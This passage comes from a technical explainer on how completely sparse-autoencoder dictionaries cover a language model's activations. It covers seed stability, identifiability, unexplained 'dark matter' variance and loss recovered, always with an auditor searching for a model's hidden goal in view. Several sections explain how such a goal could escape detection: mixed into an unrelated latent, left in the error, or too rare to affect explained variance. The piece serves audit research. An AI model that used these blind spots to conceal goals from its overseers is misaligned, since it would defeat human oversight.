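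The unshared latents had worse descriptions on average, but some descriptions were good, so an auditor cannot ignore all of these latents as noise. One of them activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of whether a language model could use it to recognise text that activates the latent, yet the latent's similarity to the one it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

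### How often a latent reappears

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated each latent's reappearance probability, the chance that it would reappear in another training run, instead of classing it as shared or unshared. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, again with the same text in the same order. They chose one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the anchor latent's. They divided this count by 95 to estimate the probability.

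The average was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. About 52 per cent were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

At a reappearance rate of 0.75, reading one dictionary would cover about 80 per cent of the contents of two pooled dictionaries. This is much higher than the 59 per cent for Llama, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and a different model, and they did not require the encoder directions to agree. They also allowed several latents to share a partner, but this probably matters little, since one-to-one matching gave them nearly the same results.

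The average also overstates the share of all features found across many runs that one dictionary contains, because latents with a high reappearance probability are more likely to be in the anchor. Suppose 10 features each appear in a dictionary with probability 0.9, and 90 others each appear with probability 0.1. A typical dictionary contains nine of each kind, so its latents have an average reappearance probability of 0.5, but it contains only 18 of the 100 features.

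Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the unstable latents matter. They set randomly chosen latents to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on that reconstruction. Because unstable latents activate on fewer tokens (0.18 per cent on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones), the researchers zeroed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, zeroing the unstable latents had only a small effect on either measure, while zeroing the stable ones worsened both much more.

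Descriptions of unstable latents often concern spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". An auditor who therefore reads only the stable latents could miss one for a rare goal. The masking test gives such a latent little weight, as coverage by activation does, because it averages over ordinary text.

Reappearance across seeds is more useful as a check on descriptions. When the researchers trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, some latents still received descriptions with high scores, but few of them were stable. An auditor who relied on descriptions alone could mistake a dictionary of an untrained network for an informative one.

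Pooling latents from several runs can also make a dictionary more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the latents, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. This would give an auditor a more stable denominator for search coverage, but the method discards latents that only a few runs found.

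### Sparsity, training time and penalties

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients, on Pythia-70m. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, and they used three seeds for each of three values of k. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other dictionaries. After a billion tokens, 64 per cent of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56 per cent at k = 128, but only 3.4 per cent at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

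Longer training raises the share of stable latents at the lower values of k. At k = 64, among latents that were clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion. In GPT-2, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Both teams used the same text order for every seed, which Lim and colleagues think makes the dictionaries easier to match. Fully independent runs might agree less.

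Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, share more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs do, even at similar sparsity. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 had only 0.3 per cent unstable latents, compared with 9.8 per cent for a TopK SAE with k = 64. By choosing the ReLU SAE, the auditor would get a more reproducible list but leave more of the variance unexplained, with an FVU of 0.167 instead of 0.108.

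Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found that a penalty on the SAE's weights can also raise the shared fraction for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m. Under a strict matching rule like that of Paulo and Belrose, the share of live latents common to three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, at k = 40 the penalty left only about 1,700 of 16,384 latents alive. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, and much of the percentage increase comes from having fewer live latents.

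Jedryszek and Crook studied the same layer of the same model as Lim and colleagues, but without the penalty, fewer than 10 per cent of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another dictionary. Their dictionaries were twice as large and other training details differed, so it is hard to say why the results differed. An auditor could not apply a stability figure from one of these studies to a dictionary trained differently.

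An auditor with a single dictionary can at least estimate which latents are stable, meaning that they would reappear under another seed. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from one run, such as how often a latent activates and how close its nearest neighbours are. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time. The most predictive single statistic was the closeness of a latent's neighbours. Latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to be stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions.

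### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Latents with similar directions can activate on different inputs, as feature sharding showed within one dictionary. Lim and colleagues found that this is uncommon for stable latents and their matches in Pythia-70m. At k = 64, the activity of a latent and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation with the latent. This does not establish that a latent and its match play the same part in the model's computation.

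Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, directly tested whether matched latents from different seeds have similar effects on a network's output, though in networks that process images. The test removes one latent's contribution from a layer, runs the later layers, and records the change in the output. It then does the same with the latent's match from another seed. The pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

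Li used five seeds in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE, or 640 per setting. In a middle layer of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, only 50 of the 640 (8 per cent) kept their effect in all four other dictionaries. In a late layer of SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions, 211 (33 per cent) did. The highest figure was 368 (58 per cent), for a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. Almost none of the pairs passed when Li replaced the second latent with one from a control dictionary.

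Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, but in the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold failed. If language models behave the same way, an auditor who matches latents by direction will count some in the second dictionary as examined even though they do something different from the ones already examined.

### Subspaces as a unit of coverage

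Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs are more alike as groups than individually. They measured each group's effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those the latents hardly use. In GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable group in one run also accounted well for the unstable group in another. So the unstable latents of different runs seem to lie in different directions within much the same subspace.

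An experiment with artificial data shows how SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn different latents. The researchers created 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 with almost every seed. Latents for the 20 features reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the plane itself matched across runs far better than chance. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run learned a different set. The researchers do not claim that this explains all instability in real models.

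If coverage were measured in dimensions instead of latents, it would not depend on which directions a run chose within a subspace, and splitting a latent would not enlarge the total. But a subspace's share of the dimensions can differ from its share of the features. The plane in the experiment makes up 2 of 32 dimensions, or 6 per cent, and contains 20 per cent of the features.

The total is also too small, because 768 independent directions span the whole space, while a layer of GPT-2 represents more than 768 features if the superposition hypothesis is right. Reading the 768-latent dictionary from the previous section could count as complete coverage by this measure, even though that dictionary has no latent for "make sure".

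Auditors would also lose descriptions. They can describe a single latent by reading the texts that activate it, but a plane contains infinitely many directions, and one could represent a hidden goal while those around it represent fragments of words. Knowing the plane narrows the search, but the auditor would still have to find out what its directions represent.

If a latent has no good match in the second dictionary but the two dictionaries span the same subspace, a weighted sum of the second dictionary's latents might still reproduce its effect. Li tested this by fitting such sums using all the latents in the second dictionary. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 poorly matched latents, and at most 11 of them passed. A weighted sum may point in the right direction, but the second dictionary's latents activate on the wrong inputs.

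### Identifiability

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines what it would mean for the seed not to matter. Suppose two SAEs train independently on unlimited data from the same source. For each activation, an SAE's encoder computes a list of coefficients, called a code. The SAE model is nearly identifiable if reordering the second SAE's latents, and flipping the signs of some, can bring both its dictionary close to the first SAE's dictionary and its codes close to the first SAE's codes on practically every activation.

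The condition on codes is necessary because even a fixed dictionary can permit different codes. Let activations have two numbers and let the dictionary have four latents:

- latent 1: (1, 0)
- latent 2: (0, 1)
- latent 3: (0.8, 0.6)
- latent 4: (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (7, 7) equals 7 times latent 1 plus 7 times latent 2, and also 5 times latent 3 plus 5 times latent 4. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly. Two SAEs with this same dictionary could therefore activate different latents on the same token. An auditor who describes latents by the texts that activate them would then write different descriptions for the same directions.

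Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary of this kind to prove an impossibility theorem. For any continuous encoder that activates at most k latents at a time, they construct another that reconstructs every activation equally well. If the first encoder's reconstructions make some use of the plane containing the ambiguous latents, the two encoders activate different latents on some inputs. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not how often SAEs learn them.

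The example also suggests why ReLU SAEs are more stable. The coefficients add up to 14 in the first code and 10 in the second, so a penalty on their sum favours the second. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has no such penalty to favour either code.

Mathematicians use the restricted isometry property to rule out this ambiguity. It requires that whenever a few latents combine, the resulting vector is about as long as the list of coefficients. In effect, the latents in any small group must be nearly perpendicular. The example is far from meeting this requirement, because subtracting the second code from the first gives (7, 7, −5, −5), which has a length of about 12, but the corresponding sum of latents is zero.

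Nobody could check this for every group in a real dictionary. With 4,096 latents and k = 40, there are more than 10^96 groups. Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate version that applies only to groups the SAE uses. It combines the latents active on one activation with those active on another, and requires the property to hold for the combined group. They prove that two SAEs that meet this condition have nearly the same dictionary and codes if reconstruction error is low and the data are varied enough. They later strengthened the assumption about variety, after a computer-checked version of the proof showed that the original assumption was too weak.

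Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) describe an older condition for unique codes in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*. Codes with at most k active latents are unique if the smallest set of latents in which one is a weighted sum of the others has more than 2k members. Activations in Pythia-70m have 512 numbers, so any 513 latents include such a set. At k = 256 the condition requires more than 512 members, so a dictionary can satisfy it only if the smallest set has exactly 513. This may partly explain why so few latents were stable there.

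Nelson and colleagues modified a TopK SAE by allowing negative coefficients, penalizing violations of the approximate condition, and giving the encoder several steps to compute the code. On artificial data with random features, the share of active latents on which two runs agreed rose from 0.11 to 0.997. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, where each row adds one change to the row above. Agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

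| SAE | Squared error | Similarity of matched directions | Agreement on active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Several encoder steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

With k = 40, an agreement of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 latents active on a token correspond between runs. Allowing negative coefficients raises this to about 31. The full version has the lowest error, and its coefficients differ less in size between runs than the ordinary SAE's, but its runs agree slightly less on which latents are active. The researchers suspect that training fails to find the best solution on real activations. For now, the modified SAEs reduce the influence of the seed but do not remove it.

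### Features that every run misses

If a later design satisfied the definition perfectly, the coverage fraction would no longer depend on the seed, but the dictionary could still be incomplete. For example, an SAE with a single latent that may take negative coefficients minimises the squared error by learning the direction in which the activations vary most. If one direction clearly dominates, every run will learn it and miss everything else.

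Even a large dictionary can be incomplete. All runs minimise the same loss on the same kind of text, so they tend to omit the same features, those that lower the loss least. A low FVU does not rule this out. If a feature never occurs in the training text, omitting it does not raise the loss in any run.

Nelson and colleagues therefore do not claim that their SAEs recover the true features, or that two runs will agree on data unlike their training data. Other theorems do guarantee recovery, but Dorrell points out that they require specific assumptions about the data, such as that features are extremely sparse. An auditor relying on one of these theorems would have to show that its assumptions hold for the network being audited.

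Reappearance probabilities cannot reveal such omissions either, because researchers can estimate them only for latents that at least one run has found. In the earlier example, a dictionary has an entry for the hidden goal with probability 0.4. If each seed gave an independent chance of an entry, reading a second dictionary would raise the probability that at least one of them has it to 0.64. But if the entry's presence depends only on the loss, the probability stays at 0.4 however many seeds the auditor tries.

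## The part of Gemma 2's activations that dictionaries leave unexplained

Every count of latents so far has changed with the dictionary's size or seed. An auditor can instead measure how much of the activations' variance the dictionary explains. The space is then the total variance of the activations on some body of text. The searched fraction is 1 − FVU, where FVU, the unsearched fraction, is the reconstruction error divided by the total variance.

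This measure has several advantages. The total depends only on the network and the text, so it stays the same when someone trains a larger dictionary. Splitting or duplicating a latent raises the figure only if the reconstruction improves. In the coloured-shapes example, the dictionaries with six and nine latents both describe every input perfectly, so both explain 100 per cent. The measure can also compare dictionaries that share few latents, because it doesn't require matching one latent with another. It also changes much less than a count does. Across the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, coverage by count fell by a factor of 128, while the squared error fell by a factor of 2.4.

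These advantages hold only if the auditor has read the whole dictionary. If every colour and shape adds an equally long vector and all the vectors are perpendicular, an auditor who has read only the latents for "blue" would still get 17 per cent in the small dictionary and 33 per cent in the large one. From here on, we assume the auditor has read and understood every latent.

### Predicting the error from the activation

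In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAE reconstruction error. They used 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations per layer. They fit their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

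They first tested whether a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation could predict the squared length of the error on that token. They report R² values (the share of variance a prediction accounts for) of 0.70 to 0.95, though their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few and last few layers. In most layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity or the activation's length did much worse.

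One explanation is that the error contains many features that the dictionary lacks. If their directions are nearly perpendicular, each active feature adds its own amount to the error's squared length, and a weighted sum can detect which features are active.

Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the whole error vector with a linear map, a matrix that turns an activation into a predicted error. R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. If a dictionary ignored the third number of every activation, for example, the error would be (0, 0, h₃), which a linear map can predict exactly. An auditor can learn from such a prediction which part of the activation is missing, but not what that part represents.

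The predicted error and the activation have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 per cent too short, and if the map only corrected for this shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a similarity near 1.

They call the part of the error that the map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. An activation h is a linear function of itself, so whatever a linear map can't predict in h − ĥ must come from the reconstruction ĥ. Nonlinear error is therefore the part of the SAE's output that isn't a linear function of the activation, with its sign reversed. Despite its name, it doesn't directly measure nonlinear structure in the network.

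### The curve for layer 20

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes with an L0 of about 60. The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 of the total variance at every size. The whole error followed the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317),

where W is the number of latents. The table splits the values of this curve into three parts. Absent features are the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows, linear error is here the predictable part that remains, and nonlinear error is the constant 0.122.

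| Latents | FVU | Absent features | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 16,777,216 (extrapolated) | 0.200 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

An auditor would report 69 per cent coverage after reading the smallest of these dictionaries and 78 per cent after reading a million latents. Each doubling of the dictionary's size reduces the number of missing features by about a fifth, so halving that number takes roughly nine times as many latents. If the curve holds, no dictionary of this kind will explain more than 81 per cent of the variance.

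The constant term goes back to Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. They had expected the error to approach zero, but a curve with a constant fitted much better. In their formula, the constant depends on k, the number of active latents:

floor = e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085).

This gives 0.199 for k = 32, 0.189 for k = 60 and 0.177 for k = 128. The value for k = 60 is close to the value for Gemma, but the models, layers and types of SAE differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The floor depends partly on k, which the designer chooses.

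The floor could also be too high if longer training would lower the error of the largest SAEs. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted similar curves at six layers of Gemma 2, including layer 20 of the 9B model. A formula with a constant fit better than three alternatives at five of the six layers, after a penalty for extra parameters. But they first discarded 9 of 212 data points because the error had risen as the dictionary grew. Most of those points came from SAEs of the two largest sizes, which they note are the furthest from having finished training.

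The nonlinear error stays constant in the table, but at two other layers of each Gemma model, Engels and colleagues found that it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. They had few SAEs to compare at those layers.

In principle, the unexplained part could shrink to zero. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent in every direction. This dictionary would explain 100 per cent of the variance but would not help an auditor, because its latents would follow no structure in the network. Gao and colleagues also warn that comparing the errors of dictionaries of different sizes is not entirely fair, because more latents make a low error easier to reach. The 81 per cent forecast therefore applies to SAEs trained in the usual way, and a higher figure would not necessarily mean a better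 search.

### What the remainder might consist of

Engels and colleagues suggest a model in which the error has three sources:

h − ĥ = unlearned features + dense part + introduced error.

Unlearned features are directions that the dictionary is too small to include. The dense part is whatever the network represents that a sum of a few directions cannot express, which could include noise. Introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes about features it has learned, such as a slightly wrong direction or coefficient.

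Coverage depends on which of the three sources the unexplained variance comes from. The dictionary with a million latents explains 78 per cent of the variance. If the whole remainder consists of unlearned features, the auditor has searched 78 per cent. If the nonlinear error is all introduced error, it belongs to features already in the dictionary, and counting it as searched raises coverage to 90 per cent. If everything below the floor is noise, it contains nothing to find, and leaving it out of the total gives 96 per cent.

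The falling part of the curve is the best evidence for unlearned features. To look for more evidence, Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 latents and trained one new SAE on its linear error and another on its nonlinear error. The first left about 54% of the variance in its error unexplained, and the second about 59%. A language model was also about 5 percentage points more accurate at recognising the first SAE's latents from their descriptions. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but the differences are small and come from the errors of a single SAE.

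The second round of training still explained more than 40 per cent of each part. If the errors left by the two new SAEs are uncorrelated, adding their output to the original reconstruction would lower the FVU from 0.31 to about 0.18, slightly below the supposed floor. This is consistent with the curve, which describes SAEs with about 60 active latents, because the combination would use more. But it means that latents can still describe some of the variance below the floor.

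*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* proposes that activations contain a low-dimensional component that is important to the model's computation but active too often to suit a sparse dictionary. The paper tests this by adding a small linear channel beside the SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A 24-dimensional channel reduced the number of latents that are active on a large share of tokens by up to 84 per cent. If the proposal is right, an auditor who relies on latents needs a separate method for the dense component, however large the dictionary is.

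Zaher and colleagues instead emphasise curvature. Near any point, a curved surface looks almost flat, and a few directions can describe the flat approximation but not how the surface curves away from it. They trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces that varied independently in dimension and curvature. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. On curved surfaces of at least seven dimensions, curvature alone accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in the largest dictionary's error, compared with 23 per cent for dimension. At the six Gemma layers, the floor rose with curvature but also with dimension, so the two explanations cannot be separated using those layers.

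The researchers argue that curvature should leave an error even in a dictionary of unlimited size. That can't be true of every dictionary, since one with a latent in every direction would leave no error. They conclude only that the error falls slowly over the dictionary sizes anyone can train.

If curvature is the cause, calling the remainder unsearched may be too harsh. Suppose the network represents the time of year on a circle, which is covered by 12 latents spaced 30 degrees apart, and only the nearest latent activates. The latents would leave about 2 per cent of the squared length unexplained on average, but an auditor who had read their 12 descriptions would know what the circle represents.

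**Errors by the encoder.** Even when the dictionary contains the right directions, the encoder can activate the wrong latents or give them the wrong coefficients. In the toy example from the first section, it reconstructed (2.1, 3.3, 3.9) from latents 1 and 2 with coefficients 2 and 5, leaving a squared error of 0.11. Coefficients of 2.1 and 5.1 would have reduced this to 0.09, the lowest possible with two latents. The encoder's choice of coefficients therefore added 0.02 to the error, and the other 0.09 came from using only two latents. No direction was missing, because adding latent 4 and using coefficients of 1.725, 5.5 and 0.625 reconstructs the activation exactly.

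To test how much a better encoder would help, Engels and colleagues used gradient pursuit, which keeps the dictionary but chooses the active latents afresh for each activation, one step at a time. With the same number of latents as the original encoder, total FVU fell by only 3 to 5 per cent, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. Gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best combination, but the result suggests that the encoder causes little of the remainder. It doesn't rule out introduced error from slightly wrong directions, because gradient pursuit doesn't change the directions.

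Encoder errors involve latents that are already in the dictionary, which might help an auditor. But the descriptions of these latents may omit texts on which the encoder wrongly leaves them inactive. For example, the description of the latent for words that start with S may omit "short" because the encoder leaves the latent inactive on that word.

Gao and colleagues suggest that part of an activation could be unstructured noise. When they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional vectors, the error fell in proportion to n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^(−0.26) on GPT-2 activations of the same length. Over the limited range of SAE sizes trained so far, such a slow decline would look almost constant.

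The network seems to use the remainder. When Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on the reconstruction and added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, the model recovered predictive performance roughly in proportion to the size of the part they restored, so neither part can safely be left out of the total. The test can't show where the error comes from, because correcting an SAE's mistake would also improve the predictions.

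The split depends on an assumption about how features are arranged. Engels and colleagues tested the split on artificial activations made from an SAE's own latents, where they could add a known amount of noise. Noise in the activations had a correlation of 0.98 with their estimate of the dense part, and noise in the reconstructions had a correlation of 0.90 with their estimate of introduced error. But when they built the activations from random directions instead, the method failed, because the error it classed as nonlinear varied with the number of missing features even without noise. The numbers in the table are therefore credible only to the extent that the network's features resemble an SAE's latents.

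### Which features an optimal dictionary can omit

Dorrell's theory of optimal dictionaries also describes the error left by a dictionary with unlimited latents. Suppose the error on a token has length e, and a new latent pointing along it activates with a small coefficient c. Under the loss from the first section, the latent reduces the squared error by 2ec − c² but raises the penalty by λc, so it helps only if e is greater than λ/2. Training can therefore leave an error of up to λ/2 on every token, whatever that error represents. This threshold applies to penalties on the sum of the coefficients. Gemma Scope penalises the number of active latents, which would lead to a different threshold.

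A second result restricts which features can stay in the error of a smaller dictionary. Let s be the strength of a missing feature minus its average, and let σ² be its variance. For every latent, the cosine similarity between its direction and that of the missing feature, with the sign reversed, must lie between the smallest and largest values of

(λ/2) × s / σ²

on tokens where the latent is inactive. A feature that varies widely while each latent is inactive satisfies this easily, so the dictionary can omit it.

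If the missing feature is "labrador" and the dictionary has a latent for "dog", s has only one value where "dog" is inactive, because labradors never occur there. The permitted range shrinks to a single number, which two given directions will almost never match. Training can then lower the loss by tilting the "dog" latent towards "labrador", even if the two directions start out perpendicular.

This matters for a hidden goal that is active only in one setting, such as when the model reviews code. If the dictionary has a latent for code review, training would mix some of the goal's direction into that latent. That part would count as explained variance, but the latent's description would probably still be "code review", so high explained variance would wrongly reassure the auditor. A goal that varies independently of every latent could instead remain in the error. If that goal is rare, high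 explained variance would be little evidence that it is absent.

These conditions, like the one on pairs of latents, hold only for the text used in training. When SAEs trained on web text were applied to computer code, their errors violated the second condition, most clearly for latents that activated on white space. Those errors contained structure that a dictionary trained on code could have captured. An auditor who reports an FVU therefore has to name both the dictionary and the text it was measured on.

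### Why the auditor cannot search the remainder next

When an auditor's dictionary leaves 22 per cent of the variance unexplained, that figure is an average over error vectors, one for each token. The auditor can calculate each vector exactly, but the vectors come without descriptions and are not instances of a particular 22 per cent of the network's features. The auditor therefore has no specific area left to search, unlike a search team at sea, which can send the next ship to an unsearched position.

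The errors also lie within the span of the directions that the dictionary already contains. In the toy example, the error of (0.1, 0.3, −0.1) has a dot product of 0.1 with both latent 1 and latent 2, which the auditor has read. A weighted sum of the dictionary's directions can reproduce the error exactly.

The auditor could instead start with a list of the tokens that have the largest errors. Engels and colleagues found that the tokens a small SAE reconstructs badly are mostly the ones that a larger SAE also reconstructs badly, so the list would be fairly stable across SAE sizes. But it wouldn't identify the unlearned features, since a token may have a large error because it contains one strong unlearned feature or many weak ones.

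Training another SAE on the errors produces latents to read, but that SAE leaves errors of its own, with FVUs of 0.54 and 0.59. Dictionaries for other parts of the network help a little. Engels and colleagues could predict 6 to 10 per cent of the error at layer 20 using SAEs for the previous layer and for two components that feed into layer 20. An auditor who has read those dictionaries may already have seen some of what is missing.

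### Features that hardly affect the variance

Even if the auditor knew exactly what the remainder was, variance would be a poor guide to whether the search had missed a rare feature. Suppose that a feature is active on one token in a million, and that it makes up half the squared length of the activation there. If those tokens have activations of ordinary length, the feature contributes

0.000001 × 0.5 = 0.0000005,

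or 0.00005 per cent, of the total variance. Adding a latent that captures it perfectly would lower the FVU from 0.2190000 to 0.2189995.

A remainder of 0.186 could contain about 370,000 features of this kind. Even an FVU of 0.001, far lower than any in the table, would leave room for 2,000. A dictionary with 99.9 per cent coverage could therefore still lack every feature the auditor is looking for.

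The auditor would also struggle to measure the effect of such a feature. If its occurrences are independent, the 97,000 activations that Engels and colleagues used for testing would have only about a 9 per cent chance of including one. Without one, the measured FVU would be the same whether or not the dictionary had a latent for the feature. If the sample did include one, the error on that token could be about half the activation's squared length, which would stand out against an average of 0.2 or 0.3. An auditor who checks the errors on individual tokens can therefore notice something they would miss in the average, but only if their text activates the feature.

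Long activations cause a similar distortion, because variance depends on squared length. Gao and colleagues found that at most layers of GPT-2 Small, the activation for the first token of a passage is more than ten times as long as the others. In a passage of 64 tokens, one activation ten times as long as each of the others accounts for 61 per cent of the total squared length, so a dictionary could explain most of that total by reconstructing the first token well. Researchers can limit such effects by rescaling activations or excluding some tokens, but each choice changes the denominator of the unexplained share. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, Engels and colleagues drop the first 200 tokens, and Zaher and colleagues discard the 5 per cent of tokens with the largest relative errors and the 5 per cent with the smallest. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable,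 even for the same SAE.

Explained variance can also understate what a larger dictionary adds. Going from 16,384 to about a million latents raises it from 69 to 78 per cent. If most of the new latents represent rare features, each explains almost no additional variance, but together they could greatly increase the chance that the dictionary has an entry for a hidden goal. The probability of detecting the goal might then double, but the auditor could not infer this from the FVU.

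## Measuring coverage by what the model's output loses

Explained variance misses rare features, and it also depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Suppose a layer's activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers, a and b, with variances of 99 and 1. A dictionary that captures only a leaves 1 of the 100 units of variance unexplained, so its FVU is 1 per cent. If we multiply the weights that write b by ten and divide the weights that read it by ten, the network still gives the same output for every input. But b now has a variance of 100, so the same dictionary has an FVU of 100/199, or about 50 per cent. Coverage has fallen from 99 to about 50 per cent, although the auditor knows as much about the network as before.

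A language model's last step allows this kind of change in general. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a context vector and a token vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multiplying all the token vectors by any invertible matrix leaves the model's predictions unchanged if the context vectors are adjusted to compensate.

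Elsewhere in the network, fewer changes to the activations leave the output unchanged. Most language models normalise an activation before the next component reads it, often by dividing it by its length. Stretching b would lengthen the activation, so the next component would read a smaller a and the output would change. Rotating all the activations, or scaling them all by the same factor, can still leave the output unchanged if the weights change to match, but neither affects the FVU. Stretching b can leave the output unchanged only where the network does not normalise an activation between writing and reading it, such as after the final normalisation or among the values that an attention head copies from one token to another.

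The particular coordinates of a trained network may also be meaningful. Training often penalises large weights, and a network that stored an important property in tiny activations would need large weights to read it. The size of an activation could therefore be weak evidence that the network uses it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the idea of features as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If activations that differ by a stretch count as the same representation, the FVU has no fixed value.

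### Choosing a metric

One remedy is to measure lengths and angles with an inner product that adjusts to the coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose one for the last step of a language model, the causal inner product, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They choose it so that the directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender it refers to, are perpendicular, and they estimate it from the inverse covariance of the token vectors. Stretching an axis tenfold makes the variance along it a hundred times larger and the inverse a hundred times smaller, so the measured lengths stay the same.

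Park and colleagues concluded from experiments with Llama 2 that the choice of inner product matters a great deal. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this and a related paper, reports that the perpendicular directions appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Finding them is therefore little evidence that this inner product is the right one. This inner product is also defined for the last step of the model, whereas auditors usually want dictionaries for middle layers.

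An auditor could do something similar at a middle layer by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1. In the two-number example, the FVU would be 50 per cent both before and after the stretch. But every dimension would then count equally, so a dictionary that reproduced 384 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions perfectly and missed the others would have an FVU of 50 per cent, even if the missed dimensions were mostly noise.

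The auditor could instead weight each part of the error by its effect on the output. Suppose the output is a + b, so the missing b accounts for 1 per cent of the output's variance. After the stretch, the network reads b with a weight of 0.1, so b contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of variance, which is still 1 per cent. If the output were a + 10b, b would account for about 50 per cent in either set of coordinates. The percentage depends on how the network uses b, not on how it stores it. The effect of an error is rarely this simple in a real network, but an auditor can measure it by running the model on the reconstruction.

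### Loss recovered

A language model's prediction loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and compare the new loss with the original one. To turn the difference into a fraction, they also need the loss when the model has no information from that layer, which they get by ablating (removing) the activations:

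loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with SAE) / (loss with ablation − original loss).

The result is 1 if the reconstruction does no harm and 0 if it is as bad as the ablation. Zero ablation replaces every activation with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the average activation. Leask and colleagues report results using both ablations for their eight GPT-2 dictionaries and for two Gemma dictionaries. The table includes five of these dictionaries.

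| Model and number of latents | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 768 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| GPT-2 Small, 12,288 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| GPT-2 Small, 98,304 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32,768 | 0.985 | 0.982 |

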